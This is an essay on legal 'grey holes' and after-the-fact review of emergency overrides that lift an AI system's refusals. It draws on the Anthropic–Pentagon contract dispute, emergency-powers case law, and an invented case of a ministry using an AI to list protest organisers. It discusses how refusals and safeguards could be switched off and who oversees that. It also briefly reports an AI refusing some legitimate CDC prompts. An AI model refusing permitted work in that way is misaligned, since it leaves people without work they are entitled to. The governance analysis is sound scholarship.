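# Legal grey holes and after-the-fact review of AI emergency overrides

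## Emergency overrides of AI rules and the reviews that follow them

An emergency override of an AI rule is a decision to suspend a rule that normally binds an AI system or its users, because of a claimed emergency. The rule may be one the system itself follows, such as refusing to help plan an attack on a water plant, or one its users have accepted, such as a contract term that forbids mass surveillance. Some proposals for governing AI allow such overrides only if an after-the-fact review follows, in which someone examines whether the decision was justified and lawful. Legal scholars debated this kind of review long before AI, in disputes over governments' emergency powers. They distinguish a legal black hole, where no law constrains the official and no review is available, from a legal grey hole, where some constraint or review exists but is too weak to limit what the official does.

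What an override involves depends on where the rule sits. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, recommends that developers put rules against misuse into model specs (documents that describe how a model should behave) and the terms of government contracts, and that governments set their own rules for legitimate use. Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic, has rules in several places, which a federal judge described in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways and has customers agree to a usage policy. On the commercial version, it also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security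 customers, the safeguard only records risk scores, and the policy on military use is purely a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

The company can lift a contractual ban by saying so, and whoever runs a safeguard can switch it off. A trained refusal is harder to lift. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that changing its behaviour means training a new model to replace it. Anyone who wants to be able to override a trained refusal in an emergency therefore has to prepare beforehand, with a second model that lacks the refusal or a mode that an authorised person can turn on. A similar problem arose in 2025, outside any emergency, when the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and an email from that winter's contract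 talks describes it as "now almost resolved".

The developer, the operator or a government might hold the power to override an AI system's rules. The developer can grant exceptions to its own rules. The operator, which runs the system from day to day, can give its staff a way to switch rules off. A government can claim the power by statute or order, and may also be the operator. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but may be unable to see the emergency, or even what people are asking the model. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. An official on the spot knows more about the emergency but may also be the person who most wants to lift the rule.

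The usual way to check a dangerous power is to require permission first, such as a judge's warrant or a committee vote. Getting permission takes time, and if the emergency ends before permission arrives, requiring it amounts to a ban. Designers who want the power to be usable therefore let the official act first and have someone review the act afterwards. The drawback is that a later reviewer can only respond to the act, not stop it as a judge can by refusing a warrant.

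*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) sets out a design for who may interrupt the automated control of a city's power grids, building heating and traffic signals, and for how long. Those who can act fastest, with the least discussion, get the shortest overrides. A duty engineer who sees an immediate safety risk may pause the system for up to four hours. A municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours when measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross agreed thresholds. A standing civic board that includes community members may impose a hold of up to 30 days when the harm is persistent or systemic.

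These overrides make an automated system do less, returning it to a plan that engineers have tested in advance, such as fixed-time traffic lights. The overrides at issue here lift an AI system's refusal, which lets the system do more without a tested plan for what it does next.

### The five parts of a review

Any after-the-fact review has five parts that its designer has to settle: the trigger, the record, the reviewer, the standard of judgement and the consequence.

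The trigger is what starts the review. In Mushkani's design, the override itself is the trigger. Switching the system to its fallback also starts a timer and opens the review, so nobody has to complain. If a review starts only after a complaint, the people affected have to know that something happened to them, which people on a secret list usually don't.

The override record is the evidence of who ordered the override, on what grounds, what the AI system was asked and what it did. This record can be unusually complete because software can store every request and answer. But people must decide whether to store them and who can read them. Claude Gov's safeguard, for example, records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

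The reviewer could be the official's own superior, an inspector, a court, a parliamentary committee or a board like Mushkani's.

The standard of judgement is the test that the reviewer applies. Mushkani's is partly numerical. One measure divides the harm done to a designated group, relative to a baseline such as its electricity demand, by the same figure for everyone else. At an illustrative threshold of 1.2, a pause is warranted once the group bears at least 20 per cent more harm than others in proportion to its baseline. A reviewer can calculate this ratio from the logs, but cannot test a claim that an attack was imminent in the same way. The reviewer has to decide whether to ask if the claim was true or if it was reasonable to believe at the time, and the answers can differ. Even if the emergency was real, the reviewer still has to judge whether suspending this particular rule helped to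 meet it, and whether the override was broader or longer than necessary.

If a review finds that the override was unjustified, the consequence can be a remedy, which stops or reverses the effects or compensates the people harmed, or a sanction, which penalises whoever used the override. Mushkani's "blameless" incident reviews trace causes and lead to repairs and public reports. This approach suits an engineer who paused the traffic lights in good faith, but it is less useful against an official who made up the emergency.

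### The missile exchange

In the winter of 2025–26, an argument about emergency exceptions helped damage relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated for the company.

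Albergotti (2026) first reported on 24 February, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that Michael had put a hypothetical case to Amodei in early December. If hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them, would Anthropic refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons? According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said that the company had offered to exempt missile defence from the ban. An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that Amodei wanted officials to seek permission "patently false", and said that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

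The story changed slightly with each telling. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, the meeting is in January, and a defence official sums up Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic denied that too. Michael then gave his own version in March on the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), in which Amodei says "just call me if you need another exception" in front of 20 people. In a post on X, quoted in the lawsuit commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, Michael mentioned 15 witnesses and reported a softer answer, that Amodei "would consider an exception" for an incoming missile attack.

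Michael said in a sworn declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leadership told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the company's red lines. The passage the judge quotes does not mention a missile. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never wanted a role in approving military operations and had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Michael replied that Heck hadn't been in the room. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies, but that finding doesn't settle what Amodei said at the meeting.

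The two sides may be closer than they sound. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael says that when he raised the hypersonic missile, Anthropic's people said "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", and that they also gave him one for a drone swarm. If so, missile defence was already exempt, and the phone call was for "another" exception that nobody had thought of yet. Michael objected to the whole method of granting exceptions case by case. He said he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, and in one of his scenarios the United States has only 90 seconds to respond.

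The accounts describe three ways of dealing with an emergency. The parties can write exceptions into the contract in advance, which works for the emergencies they foresee. For other emergencies, the military can call the company, which works if someone answers in time. Or the parties can drop the company's rule and rely only on the law, which leaves no company rule to override. Neither side suggests in any of these accounts that the military might act at once and answer for it afterwards.

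An exception agreed by telephone does not trigger a review or specify a reviewer, a standard or consequences. The call may leave no record beyond two people's memories, and memories can differ widely, as those of the December meeting do. Anthropic also could not have found out later what the Pentagon did with its permission, because it cannot see the prompts.

A call would also not have resolved one of Michael's worries. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that after the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Michael feared that a guardrail or a refusal in the middle of the next operation would leave American forces at risk. Permission by telephone changes what the contract allows, but it would not stop a deployed model from refusing, because the court found that Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is deployed.

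The talks failed, and courts have since ruled both for and against the government over its measures against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government in August 2026, while an appeals court upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

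### An invented case: the ministry and the protest organisers

The missile case is awkward for thinking about review because hardly anyone doubts that shooting down a missile is justified. The following hypothetical example is harder, and later sections return to it.

A ministry uses an AI system that refuses to list protest organisers. An adviser overrides the refusal for 72 hours, citing an imminent attack on the power grid. In that time the system answers 412 requests and names 1,900 people. A review is due within 30 days.

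Forethought explains the reason for the refusal. Even dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders, and a government that wants to pursue its opponents needs civil servants, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that simply obey would remove that obstacle, and could make surveillance and the targeting of political opponents much easier. With the refusal lifted, the ministry's system processes a request every ten and a half minutes, day and night, with an average of between four and five names in each. The review can take up to ten times as long as the override lasted, and the ministry has the names throughout.

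Of the five parts, the example specifies only the trigger, which is that using the override makes a review due by a deadline. The adviser's order and the 412 requests and answers would make a good record if somebody keeps them and the reviewer can read them. The reviewer might be a judge or the adviser's own minister. The standard for the review is also unspecified, and the outcome may not help much in applying it, because if no attack comes, the adviser can say that the list prevented it and a critic can say that nobody planned one.

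Two different reviews could meet the 30-day deadline. In one, an official reads the adviser's memo, notes that it cites an attack on the grid, and closes the file. In the other, the reviewer compares the 412 requests with the intelligence about the threat and checks how many of the 1,900 people had anything to do with the grid. Even the second review might end in a critical report that changes nothing. What would the review need to make a difference to the people already on the list and to the next adviser who wants the refusal lifted?

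## Legal black holes and grey holes

If the ministry's reviewer reads the adviser's memo and closes the file, the ministry has met its 30-day deadline, but nobody has checked whether an attack on the grid was coming. Legal theorists would call this a grey hole. The term adapts "legal black hole", a phrase that English judges applied in 2002 to the American prison camp at Guantanamo Bay.

*Abbasi & Anor v Secretary of State for Foreign & Commonwealth Affairs* (2002) concerned Feroz Abbasi, a British citizen whom American forces had captured in Afghanistan. By the time the Court of Appeal heard the case, he had been held for eight months without access to a court, a tribunal or a lawyer. The judges accepted that the Americans might have good grounds for holding him, but objected that he could not make anyone examine those grounds. They could not help him themselves, because the US government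 was not a party to the case and their orders would not have bound it.

Scholars more often trace the phrase to a lecture that Johan Steyn, a judge on Britain's highest court, gave a year later. In *Guantanamo Bay*, Steyn (2003) pointed out that US courts, under the law at the time, would refuse to hear a prisoner who had medical evidence of torture, or one who said he had never been a combatant.

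In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal theorist David Dyzenhaus distinguishes legal black holes from grey holes. A black hole arises when a statute explicitly frees officials from the requirements of the rule of law or stops courts from reviewing what they do. Grey holes, which he calls "disguised black holes", have a tribunal or some other check, but its procedures make it look more like a rubber stamp than a test of the government's claims.

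He describes the weakness of a grey hole in two ways. In one passage, the constraints are so slight that the government can do more or less as it pleases. In another, the prisoner has some procedural rights but too few to contest the case for his detention. Usually both descriptions apply, but one can apply without the other. Suppose a judge reads all the secret evidence alone and frees half the prisoners. None of them could contest anything, yet the government could hardly do as it pleased. For AI overrides, it is more useful to ask how much the government is constrained, because people on a secret list will rarely be present at the review.

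Dyzenhaus gives an example from British immigration law. In 2004 the government proposed a clause that would have shielded immigration decisions almost completely from the courts. Lord Woolf, then the most senior judge in England, publicly condemned the clause, and the government dropped it. The government replaced it with a version of an existing scheme in which a High Court judge decided on written submissions alone, applicants had five days to apply, and nobody could appeal further. Woolf welcomed the change. Dyzenhaus thinks the proposed black hole diverted protest from the grey hole that replaced it, which gave the government much the same result.

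### Rule by law and the rule of law

Dyzenhaus places black holes, grey holes and proper legal protection along a continuum. Rule by law, at one end, requires only that the government have a legal warrant for what it does. The rule of law, at the other end, in the sense he defends, also requires the government to respect basic principles that protect people from arbitrary treatment. If a statute allowed a minister to lift any AI system's refusal for any reason, a minister who used it would be ruling by law. Whether the minister was also respecting the rule of law would depend on whether anyone could demand the reasons and reject bad ones. Dyzenhaus calls it a delicate matter to decide where on the continuum grey holes give way to adequate protection.

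A black hole of this kind is still a product of law, since a statute creates it. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben compares it to the *iustitium*, a Roman institution that used the law to suspend the law. Carl Schmitt, a fascist legal theorist who wrote in Germany between the wars, held the more radical view that law recedes in an emergency and leaves the sovereign to act. He defined the sovereign as whoever decides that there is an emergency. On this view, the law cannot remove the sovereign's power to act because that power never came from the law.

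The difference matters in practice because a void made by law has a text that parliament can repeal and a court can read narrowly, such as a statute that lets the minister lift refusals without review. If the minister just tells the engineers to switch the refusal off, and they obey, there is no text to repeal or interpret.

Schmitt also believed that liberals could not bear power without law, and would cover it with a thin layer of legality. Dyzenhaus thinks that much of the later writing on emergencies has proved Schmitt right. In 1948 the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter listed eleven criteria for keeping a temporary dictatorship constitutional. One was that the decision to create the emergency power must not be made by those who will hold it. Yet Rossiter's greatest example, Abraham Lincoln, had appointed himself. Other criteria limit the dictator to what is necessary, but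 if the dictator judges what is necessary, they are only points to bear in mind. The adviser in the ministry example is in a similar position to Lincoln, because the adviser both declares the emergency and lifts the refusal.

### What the courts examined

In May 1940, the British home secretary, Sir John Anderson, signed an order that put Robert Liversidge in Brixton prison. A wartime rule, Regulation 18B, let Anderson detain a person if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that the person had hostile origins or associations and needed controlling. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked what the cause was. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), four of the five judges in the House of Lords held that Anderson only had to think he had reasonable cause, whether or not it existed.

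After that ruling, a court could ask only whether the home secretary had acted in good faith, which Liversidge had not disputed. Lord Maugham, in the majority, reasoned that the evidence would often be too confidential for a courtroom and that the home secretary answered to Parliament. Lord Atkin dissented. "If A has a broken ankle", he wrote, does not mean "if A thinks that he has". He also asked who could prove that a minister had acted in bad faith.

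Regulation 18B had other safeguards. A detainee could take objections to an advisory committee, whose chairman had to explain the grounds for the detention. The home secretary could ignore the committee's advice but had to tell Parliament every month how often he had done so. Liversidge was in a grey hole because the court could examine almost nothing and the committee could not free him. Steyn said in 2003 that Atkin's reading of such rules had since prevailed, but Dyzenhaus thinks that English judges in national security cases have mostly continued to behave like the majority in Liversidge's case. Green (2021), in *In this country, amid the clash of arms, the laws are not silent*, likened a 2021 ruling against Shamima Begum to that case.

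South Africa's highest court followed the decision's reasoning in 1964 in *Rossouw v. Sachs*. The police were holding Albie Sachs, later a judge of the country's Constitutional Court, under a law that allowed up to 90 days' detention for interrogation. The statute barred courts from ordering a release, which created a legal black hole on that question. It did not mention conditions in custody, so courts could still examine them. Two judges in Cape Town held that taking away Sachs's reading matter would be a punishment, and that it would be surprising if Parliament had meant to punish someone whom no court had convicted. The higher court overruled them because it took the law's purpose to be to put psychological pressure on prisoners to talk.

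Dyzenhaus argues that this decision helped persuade the security forces that they could torture prisoners with impunity. The law provided for a magistrate to visit every prisoner weekly, and some prisoners complained. The Press reported in *Detainees in S.A* (1964) that the justice minister refused to set up an inquiry into ill-treatment on the grounds that only 48 of the 686 people then in detention had complained.

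In two cases decided on the same day in 1944, the US Supreme Court examined claims of emergency in very different ways. The government had put more than 120,000 people of Japanese descent in camps. When Fred Korematsu challenged the military order that removed them from the West Coast, the Court upheld it. In deciding whether military necessity justified the order, the majority relied on the military's own view of the danger and declined to call the order unjustified with the benefit of hindsight. In the other case, the Court ruled that the government could not detain Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whom the authorities had themselves found loyal. It looked for a statute that authorised her detention, and pointed out that the one the government relied on did not contain the word "detention".

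The statute behind the evacuation was hardly clearer. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in *Korematsu*, found no act of Congress that authorised it. So the Court required clear authority for taking away someone's liberty in *Endo* but accepted much less clear authority in *Korematsu*.

*Hamdi* (2004) concerned a man born in Louisiana whom American forces had captured in Afghanistan and detained as an "enemy combatant". The government argued that a court needed no evidence beyond a sworn declaration explaining the military's decision. The Supreme Court held that Congress had authorised such detentions when it let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against terrorism, but that Hamdi could contest his own. The leading opinion, which only four of the nine justices fully supported, allowed a military tribunal to hear the challenge, and it set the tribunal's procedures by weighing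 security against rights. Two more justices reluctantly joined to make a majority, despite grave doubts about whether such a hearing would be fair. Dyzenhaus regards the result as a grey hole, though this is the hardest of the cases to classify because the result depended on a hearing that had not yet taken place.

Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) is a tribunal with expertise in law, immigration and security. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreigners indefinitely if it considered them security risks but could not deport them because they might face torture. SIAC could examine whether a detainee really was a risk, and had to look at each case again periodically. It heard some evidence in secret, and lawyers called special advocates could challenge that evidence on the detainee's behalf. Dyzenhaus says the detainees were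 "not altogether" in a black hole, since they could go to SIAC. But he thinks they were in one in another respect, because they had no prospect of a criminal trial and the government regarded the threat as permanent.

### Deference, mistakes and secrets

A review can favour the government without being a grey hole. A judge may reasonably give weight to an intelligence officer's opinion about a bomb, as to an engineer's opinion about a bridge. Steyn thought that courts should consider which branch of government is best placed to decide a question, but should never give up their own duty to decide. We can tell honest deference from surrender by asking whether the judge would have ruled differently if the government's reasons had been bad. In *Liversidge* the answer is no, because Anderson would have won even with terrible reasons, as long as he believed in them.

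A review is nominal if it would reach the same result, with the same consequences, whether or not the official was justified. A substantive review is likely to catch an unjustified decision and can attach consequences to it. It can still reach the wrong result. For example, a reviewer might ask the right questions but believe a good liar, in which case better evidence would have changed the outcome.

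*Korematsu* is hard to place on this test. In 1984 a federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction because the government had "knowingly withheld information from the courts" about military necessity. This suggests that the justices of 1944 were deceived and might have decided otherwise if they had seen the evidence. But the majority was so ready to accept the military's opinion that it might have ruled the same way regardless. Justice Jackson, who dissented, also thought that courts could not intelligently assess military decisions.

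Secrecy is a separate problem, though it does make a grey hole more likely. Lord Maugham thought that anyone who wanted an appeal from the home secretary would have created a special tribunal that could examine all his reasons in private without telling the detainee. Such a tribunal could be quite strict despite its secrecy, whereas the Supreme Court published its reasons in *Korematsu* and still upheld the order. The historian Brian Simpson, whom Dyzenhaus discusses, doubted that even Atkin's stricter test would have helped detainees. Judges would have had to accept whatever reasons the secret services chose to give, because they had no way to check them.

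### Why a grey hole might do more harm

Dyzenhaus argues that a small amount of legality can do the rule of law more damage than none at all. Steyn ranked them the other way. He expected the planned military trials at Guantanamo to be a mockery of justice, but said that the only thing that could be worse was to leave the prisoners in their black hole indefinitely. The two may not disagree, since Steyn was thinking of the prisoners and Dyzenhaus of the legal system.

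Dyzenhaus's argument has four premises. First, a government gains legitimacy if it can claim to act lawfully. Second, a grey hole supports that claim. Third, a government that openly acted lawlessly would suffer politically. Fourth, a grey hole does not limit what the government does. If all four are true, a grey hole leaves the government as free as a black hole would, without the political damage.

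The evidence that governments value a claim of legality comes largely from South Africa. The apartheid government wanted to appear to respect the rule of law, and Dyzenhaus argues that it could claim to do so only because its judges took pride in their independence and wrote full legal reasons for their decisions. However, the International Commission of Jurists' *Erosion of the Rule of Law in South Africa* (1968) found the judges as "establishment minded" as the government, despite some courageous rulings in lower courts. But lawyers who study judgments for a living are harder to fool than most people, and a government may only need to convince its own supporters and its trading partners.

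Governments claim that their black holes are lawful, as they do with grey holes. In July 2002 the American embassy in London told Abbasi's solicitors that the United States was holding its prisoners "in accordance with the laws and customs of war". *The Guantanamo Black Hole* (MERIP, 2004) reports that officials appealed only occasionally and informally to the unprecedented nature of the situation. A grey hole adds the approval of somebody outside the government, and Justice Jackson warned about the effect of such approval in his *Korematsu* dissent. If a military commander oversteps the constitution, he wrote, "it is an incident", but once judges have reviewed and approved it, it becomes doctrine. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

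The use of *Liversidge* in South Africa more than 20 years later is good evidence for Jackson's warning. But other governments can also copy what happens in a legal black hole, even though no judge has approved it and lawyers cannot cite it in court as a precedent. Steyn cited research by the Yale professor Harold Koh showing that foreign governments had already pointed to Guantanamo to justify their own treatment of prisoners.

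The weakest premise is that an open black hole will hurt the government politically. Guantanamo was about as open as a black hole can be, and Steyn observed that there was very little protest in the United States until the government began to hold American citizens in the same way. In a later lecture, *The Enduring Value of the Rule of Law* (UCT News), he still described the camp as lawless. Voters may not mind if the people who suffer are foreigners or an unpopular minority. MERIP wondered whether some releases were a panicked response to the Supreme Court's decision in November 2003 to hear the prisoners' cases, or favours to friendly countries. If the government did panic, it was more afraid of judicial review than of public opinion.

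Some evidence points the other way. The British immigration clause of 2004 was an open attempt to create a black hole, and the government withdrew it after a public row. But the protest came partly from judges defending their own role, and it faded once the government gave them a smaller role. Perhaps open lawlessness causes a government political trouble when it offends people with influence, which protest organisers on a ministry's list may not have.

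### Sunstein's minimalism

Dyzenhaus directs much of this argument against the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that judges in an emergency should decide as little as possible. Under this approach, which Sunstein calls minimalism, courts should require Congress to authorise any interference with liberty, insist on some kind of hearing, and otherwise keep their rulings narrow. Sunstein defends minimalism on practical grounds, arguing that judges lack the information to second-guess the government on security. But he also thinks that officials who deliberate only among themselves tend to reinforce each other's views, so a debate in Congress is a useful check, and that Congress will probably give its permission when there is a good argument for it.

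On this view, *Korematsu* and *Endo* look respectable, because the government won in *Korematsu*, where Congress had authorised its action, and lost in *Endo*, where Congress had not. *Hamdi* looks better still, because it involved both an authorisation and a hearing.

Dyzenhaus replies that neither requirement has much force as Sunstein applies it. If "necessary and appropriate force" counts as permission to detain a citizen, then almost any vague statute could authorize detention, and Congress's check disappears. The hearing does not help much if the government can design it to give the prisoner no real chance of winning. Judges who follow Sunstein would then have to certify the result as lawful.

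Dyzenhaus even prefers Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in *Hamdi*, which would have let the president detain enemy combatants without any authority from Congress. Thomas at least did not make this power look legally constrained, and Dyzenhaus sees that as an advantage because no government would want to defend its actions on those terms. He also prefers Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent, which insisted that Congress must suspend habeas corpus, the procedure for making a jailer justify a detention in court, before the government could hold a citizen this way. Scalia would have accepted a black hole only if Congress openly created it.

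This preference depends on the premise about political harm, which one of Sunstein's own arguments gives reason to doubt. He argues against giving the president a free hand partly because taking liberty away from a selected group is likely to do the government little political harm. If he is right, Thomas's candour might protect prisoners very little, and a weak hearing could help them more than an honest admission that they will get none.

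### How much a weak review can do

The claim that a grey hole does not limit the government is partly true by definition, since a review that did limit it would not be a grey hole. It is more useful to ask whether reviews that look empty really are. Steyn notes that during the Gulf War of 1991, the American military held about 1,200 hearings to decide who its prisoners were, and found that about two-thirds were not combatants. The military was reviewing its own captures, and it still found that its first assumption was wrong about hundreds of prisoners.

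Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, defends thin procedure for a different reason. He accepts that courts will fail to test detentions properly during an emergency, but he would still require the authorities to bring each suspect before a judge and explain the grounds for detention. The suspect could not contest those grounds, but their name would be on record, so they could not simply disappear. If the government turned out to have made up its reasons, the suspect could later use the record to claim compensation. Ackerman relies on politicians to end the emergency. The legislature would have to approve the emergency very quickly and then keep renewing it, each time by a larger majority, so that eventually a small minority could stop it.

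Dyzenhaus objects that Ackerman does not trust judges to restrain the government in an emergency, yet expects them to step in if the government ignores these rules. This objection is fair against the political mechanisms but weaker against the point about records, because a judge who is too timid to free anybody can still record a name, and somebody braver may read it years later.

Korematsu's case shows that a court record can be valuable, though it may take decades to have an effect. He lost in 1944, but his conviction was still on record 40 years later for a judge to overturn. In 1988 Congress admitted that the government had acted without adequate security reasons and provided payments to those it had interned. Liversidge also lost, but because he had been allowed to sue, Atkin could write a dissent. *Liversidge v. Anderson in Retrospect* credits that dissent with bringing the case to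 national attention the next morning, and The Spectator (1941) called it "incisive and uncompromising" that same week.

Judges have also reviewed emergency powers more strictly than weak forums do. Foreigners held under the 2001 law challenged their detention in what became known as the Belmarsh case, after the prison. The Court of Appeal found it "impossible" to differ with the home secretary about whom it was necessary to detain. In 2004 the House of Lords disagreed, with one dissent. The majority questioned why the government needed to lock up foreign suspects without trial when it did not need to do the same to British suspects who were just as dangerous. They declared the law incompatible with human rights, largely because it discriminated.

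Dyzenhaus gives this decision only qualified praise. Only one judge in the majority, Lord Hoffmann, questioned whether there was an emergency at all. The declaration also left the law in force and could not compel the government or Parliament to change it, although they replaced the detention power the following year.

The US Supreme Court went further in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). By then the prisoners at Guantanamo had military tribunals to review their status and a limited appeal to a civilian court. Six years after the first prisoners arrived, the Court held that this was not an adequate substitute for habeas corpus and that the prisoners could go to the ordinary federal courts. This history does not clearly favour grey holes over black ones, because Guantanamo began as a black hole and the prisoners were already suing for access to the courts before the tribunals existed.

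Dyzenhaus thinks that grey holes are worse than black holes, but he wants judges to turn weak reviews into real ones, not governments to abolish them. If a statute creates a tribunal, he thinks judges should assume that the tribunal is meant to test the government's claims, and interpret its powers accordingly. Lord Atkin took this approach to the words "reasonable cause", and the Cape Town judges took it to a statute that did not mention a prisoner's books. Where judges cannot test those claims, he thinks they should say so publicly instead of approving what they have not examined.

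Other theorists doubt that judges will do either. *Legal Holes* (Ben-Asher, 2009) contrasts Dyzenhaus with the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who regards both kinds of hole as unavoidable. Oren Gross, another scholar of emergency powers, would have officials break the law openly and ask for approval afterwards.

### Two ministries

Suppose ministries in two countries each carry out the same override as in the protest organisers example and obtain the same number of names. In the first country, the emergency rules forbid any review. In the second, a board reviews every override within 30 days and has cleared all of them so far.

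The 1,900 people in each country are in the same position on the thirty-first day, because the ministry still has their names and can still use them. But only in the second country can the minister tell parliament that independent people reviewed the override and found nothing wrong. The next adviser who wants to lift the refusal can cite that clearance, as the South African judges cited *Liversidge*. Critics in the first country need only read out the rule that forbids review, while critics in the second have to show that the board would have cleared the override whatever had happened. A perfect record of approval doesn't prove that, because every override might have been justified.

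By Dyzenhaus's argument, the second country would be worse off, provided that the first country's government suffers politically for its honesty. That depends on people knowing about the override. The public knew that Guantanamo existed, even if they did not know what happened inside. But an adviser can lift a refusal on a ministry's computer without building anything or moving anybody, and the people on the list may never hear of it. If the rule that forbids review is public but every use of it stays secret, the minister has no scandal to fear, and an open black hole loses its main advantage.

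If the board has to collect the 412 requests and answers and keep them where the ministry cannot delete them, a later court or a new government can find out what the system was asked and who was named. The people on the list could then have the basis for compensation that Ackerman had in mind. Reconstructing any of this would be much harder in the first country if the ministry had wiped its logs. But if the board sees only the adviser's memo, its file will contain a claim that an attack was coming and a note that the board accepted it, which would help the minister more than anyone on the list.

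## Whether emergency review can be more than form

The board in the second country may have cleared every override because every one was justified. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, would expect it to clear them all even if some were not. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), he argues that black and grey holes are built into American law and that hoping to remove them is utopian. If he is right, the designers of AI overrides can choose only between no review and a pretence of review, so a promise of later review is worth very little.

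### Why Vermeule thinks the holes are unavoidable

Vermeule writes about the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that controls how US federal agencies make rules and decide cases. An agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Courts must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

Vermeule argues that legislators cannot foresee the next emergency, so they can name the official who may act but not the facts that would justify acting. He takes this point from Carl Schmitt, along with the warning that officials may discard even the procedure for declaring an emergency if the emergency seems to demand it. Legislators therefore write exceptions and vague standards. They would need some vagueness even outside emergencies, because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) covers many agencies with very different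 problems.

The APA's exceptions produce the black holes. Donohue (2026) explains in *The National Security Administrative State* that the APA does not count military commissions or "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" as agencies, so nobody can use it to get an injunction against them. Rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function" need no public notice or comment. The Supreme Court has also held that the APA does not cover the president's own decisions, although courts can still review whether they are constitutional. Epstein reports in *Administrative Law Consequentialism* that Vermeule found judges treating agencies' conduct as outside the APA without analysing whether an exception covered it.

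Vague standards produce the grey holes. An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds "for good cause" that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to the Department of Transportation's *Good Cause To Waive Notice and Comment*, the only formality is that the agency must publish this finding with a brief statement of reasons. Vermeule calls phrases like "good cause" and "arbitrary" adjustable parameters because judges can apply them more or less strictly without changing the wording.

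Vermeule thinks judges will loosen their standards of review in a crisis. They believe that the government knows more than they do, and that the gap widens in an emergency. Even a judge who doubts the government's information or motives knows that judges make mistakes too, and that a mistaken ruling could endanger the country. Lawsuits also cause delay when time is short. So he considers vigorous review in an emergency "logically possible" but "institutionally impossible".

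Vermeule argues that if reformers told judges to apply a stricter test, the new test would also contain words like "clear" or "reasonable", which lower courts would again interpret according to how serious the emergency seemed. Dyzenhaus and others hope that judges will fill the gaps with principles of fairness, but Vermeule calls this a "hopeless fantasy".

Legislators almost certainly need elastic standards, but judges can tighten such standards as well as loosen them, so the argument depends on Vermeule's claim about how judges behave. His earlier article *Holmes on Emergencies* (Vermeule 2008) describes a judge who did tighten one. Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes first upheld emergency rent control and later struck it down. On the article's reading, Holmes treated the existence and duration of an emergency as questions of fact, on which judges should give weight to what officials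 tell them but make the final decision themselves.

Holmes's second ruling came after the emergency had had time to pass, as an after-the-fact review does. Some of Vermeule's reasons are weaker then. A reviewer who examines the ministry's override a month later cannot delay it, because it ended after 72 hours. But the ministry would still know more about the threat than the reviewer, and could warn that a critical report would make officials hesitate next time.

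### How judges have ruled

Vermeule predicted that lower courts would defer more to the government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. To test this, Epstein collected 296 rulings, dating back to 1971, in lawsuits over classified documents that the government had refused to release. Judges sided with the government in 70.7 per cent of the 157 rulings before the attacks and 74.1 per cent of the 139 afterwards, an increase that was not statistically significant. In the federal courts of Washington, D.C., which handle most such cases, the rate rose from 69 to 70 per cent. Elsewhere it rose from 73 to 81 per cent, but that difference could also be due to chance.

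Epstein overstates this finding by treating it as substantial evidence against Vermeule. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 14, so a fairly large increase remains possible. Vermeule also thinks grey holes exist in ordinary times, and a government win rate above 70 per cent in secrecy cases, in both calm and crisis, is consistent with that.

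*Judging National Security Post-9/11* (Sunstein 2008) examines how federal appeals courts decided national security cases after the attacks. The courts ruled against the government about 15 per cent of the time. Sunstein considers that rate low, but not low enough to show that judges were following a broad rule of deference. Vermeule could answer that he never claimed every case was decided in advance, and that the average may hide some types of case in which the government always wins. Sunstein also found that the courts were no more willing to rule against the government in later years than just after the attacks, which weakens the hope that reviewers will become braver as the danger recedes.

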